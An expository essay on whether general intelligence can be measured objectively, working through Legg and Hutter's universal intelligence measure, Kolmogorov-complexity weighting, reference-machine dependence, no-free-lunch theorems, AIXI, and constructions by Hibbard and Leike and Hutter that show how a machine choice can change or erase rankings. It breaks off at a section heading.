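# Whether General Intelligence Can Be Measured Objectively: Universal Measures and the Choice of Description

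## What must be chosen before a general agent can be scored

A universal measure of intelligence is a rule that gives any agent, whether human, animal or machine, a single number for how well it achieves goals across many different situations. An IQ score only compares a person with other people, on tasks designed for people. Machines can have senses, bodies and speeds quite unlike ours, so comparing them requires a more abstract measure. In the best-known proposal, *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) defined an agent's intelligence as its performance summed over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether such a score is objective, because how simple something is depends on the language used to describe it.

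### Agent, environment, reward and value

Legg and Hutter introduce their framework with a game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise.

The player is the agent. An agent, written π and also called a policy, is a rule that maps everything it has seen and done so far to its next action, here a guess. The environment, written μ, tosses the coins and pays out. It is a rule, possibly random, that returns an observation and a reward after each action. The observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, here 1 dollar or 0.

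An agent's value in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. That total stays finite if the stakes shrink each round, so that a right guess pays half a dollar in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on, for at most one dollar in all. With two fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so an agent that always guesses "one" has a value of 0.5 and an agent that always guesses "two" has a value of 0.25. With coins that land heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of tosses and one head in 32%, so the agent that always guesses "two" has twice the value of the other.

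### Four choices behind one number

To combine values like these into one score for the agent, someone has to choose which environments to include, what the goal is in each, how much time the agent gets, and how much weight each environment carries.

Legg and Hutter admit every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. They exclude the rest because some have no finite description and most would contain little structure for an agent to learn. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a somewhat wider set, including environments that may at some point stop returning anything. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, prefers finite machines because physics suggests that the universe is finite.

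The environment sets the agent's goal because it determines the rewards. If the coin game rewarded wrong guesses instead, the agent would see the same tosses of the same fair coins, but "always two" would earn 0.75 and "always one" would still earn 0.5. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because a tester cannot rely on words to explain a task to a machine, just as with a dog. The drawback, familiar to animal researchers, is that a low score may mean that the agent could not solve the task, or only that it never found out what the task was.

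How rewards are weighted over time matters just as much. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle for good. After 100 cycles the totals are about 90 and 36. The second agent catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles the totals are about 900 and 936. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.95 per cycle, a reward of 0.7 that is ten cycles away counts as about 0.42, and the agent has little reason to plan more than 20 cycles ahead. That may be enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg and Hutter did not want a free parameter like this in a definition of intelligence, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own schedule of rewards, so the choice of environments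 still determines how early rewards are weighed against late ones. The coin game, with its halving stakes, has a schedule that gives little reward for learning. With the biased coins, an agent that guesses "one" for three rounds, notices the bias and then switches to "two" earns 0.36, barely more than the 0.32 of an agent that never learns anything.

### Two agents and three environments

Suppose everyone agrees on the environments, the goals and the time, and only the weights remain open. Agent A and agent B face three environments:

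| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of agent A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value of agent B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| First weighting | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Reversed weighting | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

An agent's score is its value in each environment times the weight of that environment, added up. Under the first weighting:

- A scores 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.0125 = 0.5875
- B scores 0.1 + 0.125 + 0.1 = 0.325

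Under the reversed weighting:

- A scores 0.1125 + 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.2875
- B scores 0.025 + 0.125 + 0.4 = 0.55

With equal weights they tie, since each agent's values add up to 1.5. A's score minus B's is 0.7 times the weight of environment 1 minus 0.7 times the weight of environment 3, so the ranking depends on which of those two environments has the larger weight, even though neither agent's behavior changes. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking only when each agent beats the other in at least one environment. If A did at least as well as B in all three, no positive weights could put B ahead.

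### Why equal weights are not neutral

Weighting all environments equally, to avoid favoring any of them, can give every agent the same score. In the simplest case, an agent must guess one bit, and it earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. An agent that guesses 0 with probability p has an expected reward of p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second, so every policy averages one half.

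More rounds do not help a predictor if all possible sequences carry equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are 8 possible sequences of mornings and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three sequences, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. With equal weights, every rule therefore has an expected error rate of exactly one half, whether it is sensible or silly. After two tasty mornings, for example, a third tasty morning and a bad one are still equally likely, so the earlier mornings give no information about the next.

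This idea is called "no free lunch", after a family of theorems that Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives the general form, in which all algorithms perform equally under a uniform distribution over problems. Hibbard proved a similar result for agents that interact with a certain class of finite machines.

Weighting all possibilities equally is thus a strong assumption about the world, namely that nothing in it can be learned. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this assumption absurd for real situations, because someone who has only ever seen black ravens does not think a white one equally likely to come next. Wolpert replied that weights can be chosen to favour algorithm A, but just as easily to favour B, and that the uniform weighting is the average across all possible choices. He concluded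 that anyone who prefers another weighting must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average itself weights all the weightings equally, so the same objection applies to it, and Wolpert must justify his weighting as much as anyone. That seems right, but it does not justify any particular alternative. On their account, a weaker result still holds without any weights: for any fixed rule from data to predictions, there is some situation where it does badly and another rule does well.

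Legg and Hutter correctly point out that the theorems do not apply to their measure, because it weights environments unequally. This means any difference between two scores comes partly from the weights, so the weights must be justified.

Equal weights over a short list of tasks can still produce different scores, because the list can leave out the tasks that would cancel the differences. If the list includes only two of the oatmeal sequences, one with three tasty mornings and one with three bad mornings, a rule that predicts a repeat of yesterday easily beats a rule that predicts the opposite. But someone has to choose the list, and leaving a task out is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero.

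Infinite sets rule out equal weights. If each of infinitely many environments had the same positive weight, say one in a million, then a million and one of them would already weigh more than 1 in total, and the sum over all of them would be infinite. One could instead average over the first n environments on a list and let n grow, but the limit can depend on the order of the list. The weights have to shrink towards zero. As Hibbard notes, all but an arbitrarily small part of any agent's score then comes from a finite number of environments, so someone has to decide which environments those are.

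### Measuring simplicity

The standard proposal is to put simple environments first, measuring simplicity by program length. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, numbers all such machines and defines a universal Turing machine as one that can imitate all the others. Given a number i and an input x, it does what machine number i would do with x. There are infinitely many universal machines, and general programming languages such as Python and Lisp can compute exactly what these machines can. The reference machine is the universal machine, in effect the language, chosen for measuring the length of descriptions.

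The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. No algorithm can compute K exactly for every object. For an environment μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of μ. Legg and Hutter give each environment a weight of 2 to the power of −K(μ), so each extra bit halves the weight.

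These weights add up to at most 1 if no valid program is the beginning of another. If we feed coin tosses to the machine bit by bit until they spell out a complete program, a given program of length n turns up with probability 2^−n. Two different programs can never both turn up, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.

Since K depends on the reference machine, it might look hopelessly arbitrary. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two suitable universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

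|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof starts with an interpreter for V on U, a program q that makes U behave like V. Such a program exists because U is universal. Let p be the shortest program for x on V. Then q followed by p makes U produce x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of q. An interpreter for U on V gives the corresponding bound in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. Neither interpreter depends on x, so the same c works for every object. "Suitable" excludes machines that waste space. Bédard mentions a universal machine that accepts another machine's program only as a long row of 1s, and for such a machine the gap between K_U(x) and K_V(x) has no limit.

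Kolmogorov, quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), thought that c would be hundreds of bits for reasonable machines, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be practically unique. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016), however, notes that c can be arbitrarily large in practice. Even a few hundred bits, which hardly matter for a long novel, matter a great deal for the weights of environments, because complexity is in the exponent. Changing the machine can multiply or divide a weight by up to 2^c, which is about 10^30 when c is 100 bits. The environments with the shortest programs dominate the score, and a fixed number of bits makes the largest relative difference for them.

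### The same example on two machines

A two-bit change in program length can be enough to reverse a ranking of agents. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to make such a change by modifying an ordinary universal machine so that a very short program sets off a long one "buried" inside it. For example, a machine M could output environment 1 for the program 0, environment 2 for 10 and environment 3 for 110. When a program starts with 111, M runs the rest of it on an ordinary universal machine, so M can still compute everything. Machine N is identical except that 0 outputs environment 3 and 110 outputs environment 1.

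The three environments have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits on M, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their complexities on N are 3, 2 and 1 bits, so the weights are reversed. Every other environment has the same complexity on both machines, so no complexity differs by more than 2 bits, and the invariance theorem holds with c = 2. Yet A scores higher than B on M, 0.5875 to 0.325, and B scores higher than A on N, 0.55 to 0.2875.

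Adding all the other computable environments does not change which agent scores higher. Their programs all start with 111, so they have a total weight of at most 1/8. Since values lie between 0 and 1, these environments can change the gap between the agents by at most 0.125, which is less than the existing gap of 0.2625.

M and N are contrived, and a defender of the measure can fairly say that nobody would propose either. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents and simple machines, but they do not prove this. The invariance theorem cannot prove it either, because it limits how much complexities can change but does not determine the order of the agents' scores.

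### Two senses of "subjective"

Legg and Hutter call their measure objective, but Leike and Hutter call the same measure "highly subjective, because it depends on the choice of the UTM" (universal Turing machine). The two claims are compatible because "objective" has two different meanings here.

A score can be relative to a stated parameter, just as a train's speed depends on whether it is measured from the platform or from another train. Once people agree on the parameter, they get the same answer. Leike and Hutter mean this kind of dependence. A score can also be a matter of taste, in that neither the agent's behaviour nor the facts about the world settle what it should be. Legg and Hutter have something close to this in mind when they ask that a test, unlike the Turing test, not rely on the opinions of human judges. Their measure meets this requirement because it needs no judge once the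 machine is fixed.

There might be good reasons to prefer one machine over another, so a score that depends on the choice of machine is not necessarily a matter of taste. But stating which machine was used does not remove the element of taste. A tester who announces that environment 1 counts four times as much as environment 3 has not yet given a reason for that weighting.

Much of the argument about universal measures depends on whether the claim is that scores are relative to a reference machine or that the choice of machine is a matter of taste. A proof that scores change with the machine is enough to establish relativity. The further conclusion, that there is no fact about which of two agents is more intelligent, also requires that nothing singles out one machine or one family of machines that agree on the ranking. People who look for a natural machine are trying to find something that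 does, though even if they succeeded, the score would still formally depend on the machine. Others prefer to state openly whose tasks count. They accept that the score is relative and let the purpose of the test fix the parameter, so any taste enters with the purpose. A measure that uses no reference machine isn't relative to one, but it may be relative to something else, such as a choice of goals. Disputes about whose goals should count are about taste, or at least values, from the start. The case for giving up the single scale is also about taste, because if nothing settles the weights, the facts support only the three separate values of agent A. Experiments on actual systems bear only on relativity, since they can show how far a ranking moves when the weights change but not which weights are right.

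## The case for one universal measure

Legg and Hutter started from verbal definitions of intelligence. From some 70 of these, they picked ten from psychology that seemed to share a perspective. W. F. Dearborn called intelligence "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". W. V. Bingham called it the ability to solve new problems, and David Wechsler called it the ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment.

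All ten definitions describe someone dealing with a situation outside themselves. Words like "profit" and "success" imply a goal, though the definitions don't specify which one. The emphasis on learning and adapting implies that the person cannot know the situation fully in advance. Legg and Hutter condensed this into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

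Legg and Hutter's definition lists no abilities. A statement signed by 52 experts names reasoning, planning and abstract thought, among others, but Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities an agent has, including ones that humans lack. They also leave out efficiency, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. If such a machine succeeded in enough environments, it would get a high score, and Legg and Hutter accept this awkward consequence because they do not mind how it succeeds. Anyone who thinks that intelligence lies in how an agent arrives at its actions will disagree with them even before the question of how to weight the environments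 arises.

### From the sentence to the formula

The formal version is the universal intelligence of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a set E, which represents the "wide range of environments". V(π, μ) is the agent's value in μ and represents its ability to achieve goals. The rewards define those goals. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) makes simple environments count for more. Since no value exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, every score lies between 0 and 1. No general algorithm computes K, so the formula defines intelligence but is not yet a test of it.

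E contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. Legg and Hutter want the set as large as possible because they regard breadth as the difference between people and the machines of their day. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. Legg and Hutter stop at computable environments because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in any other kind. These environments can still involve chance, because the definition only requires that a program can state the probabilities. For example, a program can state that a coin has a probability of one half of landing heads, though it cannot predict the result of each toss.

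One objection to the measure is that the universe might not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics requires an incomputable process, and that quantum computers, though faster at some tasks, can compute only what a Turing machine could compute with enough time. If physicists found an incomputable process, researchers could rebuild the measure on a stronger model of computation. Even without that change, a computable approximation would remain accurate in a huge range of situations.

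They also defend E, the set of computable environments, as free of cultural bias. Every general model of computation proposed so far has the same power, so E is the same in every programming language. This is a good argument for the set, but it doesn't apply to the weights, which change with the language.

### Why simpler environments count for more

The argument for the weights starts from the agent's position. An agent has seen only so much, and many explanations fit what it has seen. Legg and Hutter use a typical IQ question: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? The expected answer is 10, because the k-th number is 2k. But the polynomial

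2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then 58. It is the same as 2k + 2(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4). The added product is zero for the first four numbers and contributes 48 to the fifth. With another multiplier in front of the product, the sequence could continue with any number at all, so the data alone cannot favour 10.

People answer 10 because they apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Test designers mark that answer as correct. Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor is part of intelligence and that a measure should reward agents for it.

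Intelligent choices only have to bring rewards on average. In another of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. For the first twelve, the player wins the note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". At the thirteenth, an intelligent player says "yes" without hesitation, and the man shoots him. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. Saying "yes" was still the intelligent choice, so a measure should not depend on a single game like this.

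Legg and Hutter weight an environment by its complexity, which is different from its difficulty. A very complex environment could give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, and it would still get a low weight. This is because the agent's hypotheses are about how the environment works, and Occam's razor applies to those hypotheses, not to the strategies that earn reward.

Agreement among test designers shows that people prefer simple rules, but not that simple rules are more often true. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses does well under Υ partly because Υ already gives simple environments more weight.

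### A refusal from decision theory

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" too vague, since people differ enormously in what they call simple, and they know of no serious basis for believing simpler environments are more likely to be real. Particles combine into galaxies and molecules into mammals, so simple and complex things exist side by side. They accept that simple rules can be useful, for example because they take less computation. They also ask why a scientist has to pick one hypothesis instead of reporting what each plausible one predicts.

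The charge that simplicity is vague is only partly fair, because Kolmogorov complexity is precise once someone has fixed the reference machine. The doubt about whether simplicity is a guide to truth is more serious, as an example from Dominitz and Manski shows. In May 2024, 54.4% of the people who answered an election poll supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of those approached had answered. The simplest assumption is that the people who didn't answer supported him at the same rate, which gives 54.4% for everyone. With no assumption at all, his support could be anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Dominitz and Manski recommend setting a limit on how far the two groups differ and defending that limit with evidence about this particular election. A limit of 10 percentage points would put his support between about 44% and 64%. Polling more people at the same response rate would not narrow the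 range, and the simplicity of the first assumption is no reason to believe it.

Their alternative comes from decision theory. A decision maker lists the possible states of the world and discards every action that another action beats or equals in all of them, and beats in at least one. Several rules are available for choosing among the rest:

- The Bayesian rule weights the states and picks the best average. Υ has this form.
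- Maximin picks the action with the best worst case.
- Minimax regret picks the action that never falls too far short of the best one available.

Dominitz and Manski treat intelligence as the ability to draw up a realistic list of states, and they call none of these rules more intelligent than the others. A realistic list is long enough to avoid false certainty but short enough to reflect what is known. They admit that "realistic" is vague.

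This is of little use for comparing agents without further choices. Agent A from the earlier example has values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in three environments, and agent B has 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Maximin ranks B higher because its worst value is 0.2, against A's 0.1. Minimax regret ranks them equally because each falls 0.7 short of the other in one environment. The Bayesian rule can rank either higher, depending on the weights.

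Over all computable environments, the two rules without weights, worst case and greatest regret, cannot distinguish between any agents. Some environments never give a reward, so every agent's worst case is 0. Others give a reward of 1 only if the agent begins by entering a password of n bits. There are 2^n possible passwords, so any agent, including one that guesses at random, has a probability of at most 2^(−n) of entering at least one of them. An agent that knew that password would get 1, so the first agent's regret is at least 1 − 2^(−n). This approaches 1 as n grows, whichever agent is tested. To rank agents, a tester has to restrict the set of environments or weight them.

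### What a defender can reply

The best reply relies on a result of Ray Solomonoff's and does not claim that simple worlds are more likely. Solomonoff showed that predictions based on a universal prior converge rapidly to the true probabilities whenever those are computable. Hutter (2005) builds on this result in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the world produces a fixed sequence of bits that a program of K bits can generate. A predictor gives each program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n) and predicts each bit by a weighted vote among the programs that have matched every bit so far. Whenever the prediction is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight predicted the wrong bit, and they drop out. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, so at most 2^(−m) is left after m mistakes. The true program never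 drops out, and its weight is 2^(−K), so m cannot exceed K. If that program is 40 bits long, the predictor makes at most 40 mistakes, however long the sequence.

The argument assumes only that some program generates the world. Short programs get more weight because the weights on an infinite list must eventually shrink, and the predictor may therefore make more mistakes in a complex world. A predictor with a different prior cannot do much better. *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* notes that the universal prior gives every string at least a constant fraction of the probability that any rival in a very wide class gives it.

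This justifies caution about the true rule, but it does not single out one set of weights. The same proof works for any positive weights. If the true program has weight w, the predictor makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. The proof also covers only predictions that later observations confirm or refute. Hypotheses about people who never answer a poll can agree on everything the pollster will ever see, so observation cannot separate them and the choice between them always depends on the initial weights. Dominitz and Manski's objection still applies to questions like that. An agent that acts may also not survive its first mistake, as the example of the man with the $10 notes shows.

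### How the measure orders agents

Legg and Hutter test their definition on a series of agents, from weak to perfect. A random agent scores near the bottom because it exploits no regularity. Deep Blue excels at chess, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue would earn little reward in most others.

They rank a basic learner above both. It keeps a table of how much reward followed each action after each observation. In 90% of cycles it takes the action that looks best, and in the rest it acts at random. A learner whose table covers the last two steps ranks higher, and a planner that also adds up its estimates of the next two rewards ranks higher still.

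The two-step memory matters in an environment with two actions, up and down. In cycle k the environment gives a reward of 2^(−k) if the agent's latest action differs from the one before, and nothing otherwise. The first possible reward comes in cycle 3, once there are two actions to compare. An agent that always alternates receives 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + …, a total of 1/4. A random agent changes its action half the time, so its expected total is 1/8.

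Legg and Hutter do not give totals for the two learners, but they are easy to estimate if both learners treat untried options as worth 0, choose at random between equals, and do not distinguish past situations by the size of the rewards:

| Agent | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Alternates from the start | 0.25 |
| Learner with two-step memory | about 0.14 |
| Random agent | 0.125 |
| Basic learner | about 0.09 |

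The basic learner does worse than chance because it rates the first rewarded action highest and keeps repeating it, and repetition earns nothing. The learner with two-step memory does discover the rule, but the first reward alone is half of the total available, and by then it has usually missed some of that total.

This is consistent with the ranking, since Legg and Hutter claim only that the basic learner beats the random agent in almost all environments. But each agent scores higher in some environments, so their order depends on how the environments are weighted. Legg and Hutter argue for the order informally, and they say it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher.

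In an environment modelled on a playground slide, an agent can earn more reward by planning ahead. Resting at the bottom in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but in the next cycle the agent slides down and receives sixteen times the reward for resting in that cycle. Over the two cycles, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting. An agent that plans ahead therefore climbs, while one that considers only the next reward usually rests.

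Legg and Hutter do not place humans on the scale, but they think some learning algorithms might score higher than humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses.

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has the highest score. It starts by giving every environment μ a weight of 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the environment would have produced that observation, then takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. Suppose there are only two environments, one of weight 1/2 that rewards "up" and one of weight 1/8 that rewards "down", with rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on at successive steps. AIXI tries "up" first and, if it gets no reward, switches to "down" for good. Its total reward is 1 in the first environment and 1/2 in the second, for a weighted score of 0.5625. An agent that tries "down" first and switches if necessary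 scores 0.375.

No agent can beat AIXI on Υ, because Υ is the expected reward under exactly the weights that AIXI uses. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this is because they derived Υ from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. So AIXI's top position is not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence. Legg and Hutter put more emphasis on other results, such as a proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. AIXI is incomputable. Its top position also depends on the choice of weights. If the weights in the small example were reversed, the agent that starts with "down" would be the perfect one.

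### Do the simplest environments decide everything?

Alexander (2019) objects in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that Υ is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. He writes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score. He proposes letting environments vote on which of two agents is better, under rules that prevent any finite group of environments from deciding the result.

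He is right that almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, since there are infinitely many environments and only finitely many programs that short. The claim about the score does not follow just because the weights halve. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, but there can be nearly twice as many environments at the next length. If their number exactly doubled every time, the total weight at each length would be the same and the sum would be infinite, so the number must grow slightly more slowly than that.

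The password environments show how slightly. A program for one of them needs a fixed part of h bits to run the game, a code for the password's length n, and the n bits of the password itself. The code for n can be about log n + 2 log log n bits long, with logarithms to base 2. Each environment therefore has a weight of at least about 2^(−h−n) / (n (log n)²). There are 2^n of them, so the factor 2^(−n) cancels, and together they weigh about

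2^(−h) / (n (log n)²)

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) shows that at most a constant times 2^(n−k) strings of n bits have a complexity below n − k, so few of these environments have a much shorter description. The total weight of all passwords longer than N bits is roughly 2^(−h) × 0.69 / log N. Without the factor 2^(−h), that is 0.10 for N = 100, 0.035 for a million bits and 0.017 for a trillion, so the weight falls by only about two thirds between 100 bits and a million.

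A better code for n makes the decline slower. With the shortest possible code, the passwords of length n together weigh about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) shows that the tail of this series shrinks at least as slowly, up to a constant, as the tail of any computable series with a finite sum. The decline can't be arbitrarily slow, because the weights must have a finite sum. K(n) must therefore exceed log n + log log n + log log log n infinitely often, a result Bédard sets as an exercise.

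How much this slow tail matters depends on h, and therefore on the machine. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu computed the first 64 binary digits of the total weight of all halting programs on one concrete universal machine, using only programs of up to 84 bits. Numbers that share their first 64 binary digits differ by less than 2^(−64), so all longer programs together weigh less than one part in 10^19. If K is measured on that machine, environments whose programs are longer than 100 bits can hardly affect a score. On the contrived machine M from the earlier example, three environments with programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits carry at least seven eighths of the weight.

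Other machines give the opposite result. If a machine had the password game built in, so that h was only a bit or two, a few per cent of the weight could lie beyond 100 bits, and a third of that would lie beyond a million bits. A machine that required 100 zeros in front of every program would have no environments of 100 bits or less, but it would rank all agents as before. The figure of 100 is therefore meaningful only for a particular machine.

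Alexander's conclusion may be sounder than his figure, because putting weight on long programs does not necessarily make agents' scores differ. An agent has one try at a password, so every agent that makes a full attempt has the same total chance of success over all passwords of a given length. Many other long programs describe a simple task with a lot of irrelevant detail, and a good agent may do about as well on them as on the plain version. If so, most of the difference between two agents' scores comes from simple structure, regardless of where the weight lies.

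Legg and Hutter would not regard this as a defect, since they expect short programs to contribute "by far the greatest" part of the sum and chose the weights to reward Occam's razor. But the weights are a problem for anyone who wants the score to reflect skill at long, intricate tasks, because mastery of chess or surgery adds almost nothing to the score by itself.

### What Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007

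Legg and Hutter list objectivity among their measure's merits, writing that it "does not depend on any subjective criteria". But shortly before, under "Unbiased", they concede that they have "not entirely removed the problem" of choosing weights, since changing the reference machine can change the rankings.

They give several reasons to expect that the choice of machine matters little. The invariance theorem limits how much any weight can change from one machine to another. Testers could restrict themselves to small machines, for example by limiting the number of states and symbols. They say the order of the simple agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. And highly intelligent agents can deal with environments of widely varying complexity, so it should matter little which of these environments a machine gives more weight.

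The theorem helps least with short programs, which carry the most weight in Υ. If the chosen machine put enough weight on the alternating environment, Υ would rank the random agent above the basic learner. That environment is not unusual, though Legg and Hutter could reply that a natural machine would also give short programs to many environments where the learner scores higher.

The argument about capable agents is sound for scores but less convincing for rankings. If an agent's value is at least 0.9 in every environment that carries noticeable weight, moving weight among those environments can hardly change its score. But it can change which of two agents ranks higher. Suppose agent C has values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 in three environments, and agent D has 0.92, 0.90 and 0.95. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, C scores about 0.815 and D about 0.804. Reversing the weights swaps the scores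 and puts D ahead, although each score changes by only about 0.01. A smaller change in weights can reverse the order of two capable agents when they are more alike.

Legg and Hutter knew of an attempt to settle which universal machine to use by identifying the simplest ones, but wrote that nobody had yet found an elegant solution. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter proved how much a contrived machine can change an agent's score.

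## The case that the score depends on the machine

Hibbard had already proved in 2009 that the choice of machine needs some constraint, because without one a single environment can determine almost the whole score.

His construction works for any computable environment μ. The new machine outputs μ for the program 1 and never halts on a program that starts with between one and n zeros followed by a 1. If a program starts with n + 1 zeros, the machine runs the rest of it as an ordinary universal machine would, so it is still universal. μ then has a complexity of one bit and a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together weigh at most 2^(−n−1). With n = 7, that is 1/256, or about 0.004. An agent that earns 0.9 in μ scores between 0.45 and 0.454, and an agent that earns 0.2 scores between 0.1 and 0.104, however well it does in other environments. If μ is tic-tac-toe, the score depends almost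 entirely on how well the agent plays tic-tac-toe.

In a longer version of the paper, Hibbard applies this to AIXI. A finite table can hold everything AIXI might do in its first n steps. From that table he defines an environment that gives AIXI a reward of 0 at each of those steps and gives some other agent a reward of 1. On a machine where this environment has half the weight, the other agent can outscore AIXI. This result is consistent with AIXI's top position, which holds only on the machine that determines AIXI's own weights.

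### A finite world where every agent ties

Hibbard also built a finite version of the measure. Each environment has a fixed number of internal states, and a table gives the next state, the observation and the reward for every combination of state and action. All tables of the same size get equal weight, and no environment may return to a state it has left. Under these conditions every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, that score is 0.5.

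The proof pairs up the tables. For each table that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, exactly one other table gives 0 there and is otherwise identical. An agent behaves the same way in both until it takes that action in that state, because everything it has seen up to then is the same. At every step, therefore, each reward occurs equally often across all the tables, whatever the agent does. The proof needs the ban on returning to a state, because without it an agent could remember which action was rewarded there and repeat it.

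Hibbard thinks the ban fits the physical world, because the second law of thermodynamics keeps the universe from returning to exactly the same state. People can still learn because similar situations tend to have similar results, and Hibbard wants the weights to favour environments where this holds. His construction with μ shows that favouring short programs is not enough without a careful choice of machine. He suggested using an ordinary programming language with numerical operations.

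He left open whether a universal machine could also make all agents score nearly the same. He could see how to do it if the measure counted every program separately, but Legg and Hutter's measure counts each environment once, however many programs produce it. Leike and Hutter later built such a machine, using a version of the measure that counts every program.

### How to rig a universal prior

Leike and Hutter treat the weighted collection of environments as one big environment, the universal mixture ξ. Acting in ξ is like acting in an environment drawn at random, with the weights as probabilities, without knowing which one was drawn. An agent's score Υ is its expected reward in ξ, and AIXI maximises this score.

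A prior is universal if it gives every environment a positive weight and the weights add up to at most 1. This is a weak requirement. If we multiply all the weights of any universal prior by 0.01 and then add 0.99 to the weight of one environment ρ, every weight is still positive and the total is still at most 1, so the new prior is also universal. For the machine, this amounts to giving ρ a very short program and putting about seven extra bits in front of every ordinary program.

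Averaging over all machines replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights for the machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) does this averaging for prediction and shows, with a theorem closely related to the mixing rule above, that the averages form the same class of priors as before.

### The indifference prior

The machine that makes all agents tie scrambles their actions. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m steps, after which rewards do not count. The machine reads the first m bits of its program as a key and runs the rest as an ordinary program. At each step where the key has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action before passing it to that program.

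With a lifetime of two steps there are four equally weighted keys: 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the agent plays 1 and then 1, the ordinary program receives 11, 10, 01 or 00, depending on the key. If the agent plays 0 and then 1, the program receives 01, 00, 11 or 10, which are the same four sequences. Whatever the agent does, each ordinary program receives every sequence of actions equally often, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward. Learning doesn't help either, because the agent cannot predict the next key bit from earlier ones, so AIXI, a random agent and an agent that tries to lose all get the same score.

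Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural. The key has to be as long as the agent's lifetime, so for a lifetime of a million steps even the shortest program has more than a million bits. If the lifetime is extended by one step but the machine stays the same, the tie can break at that last step.

### The dogmatic prior

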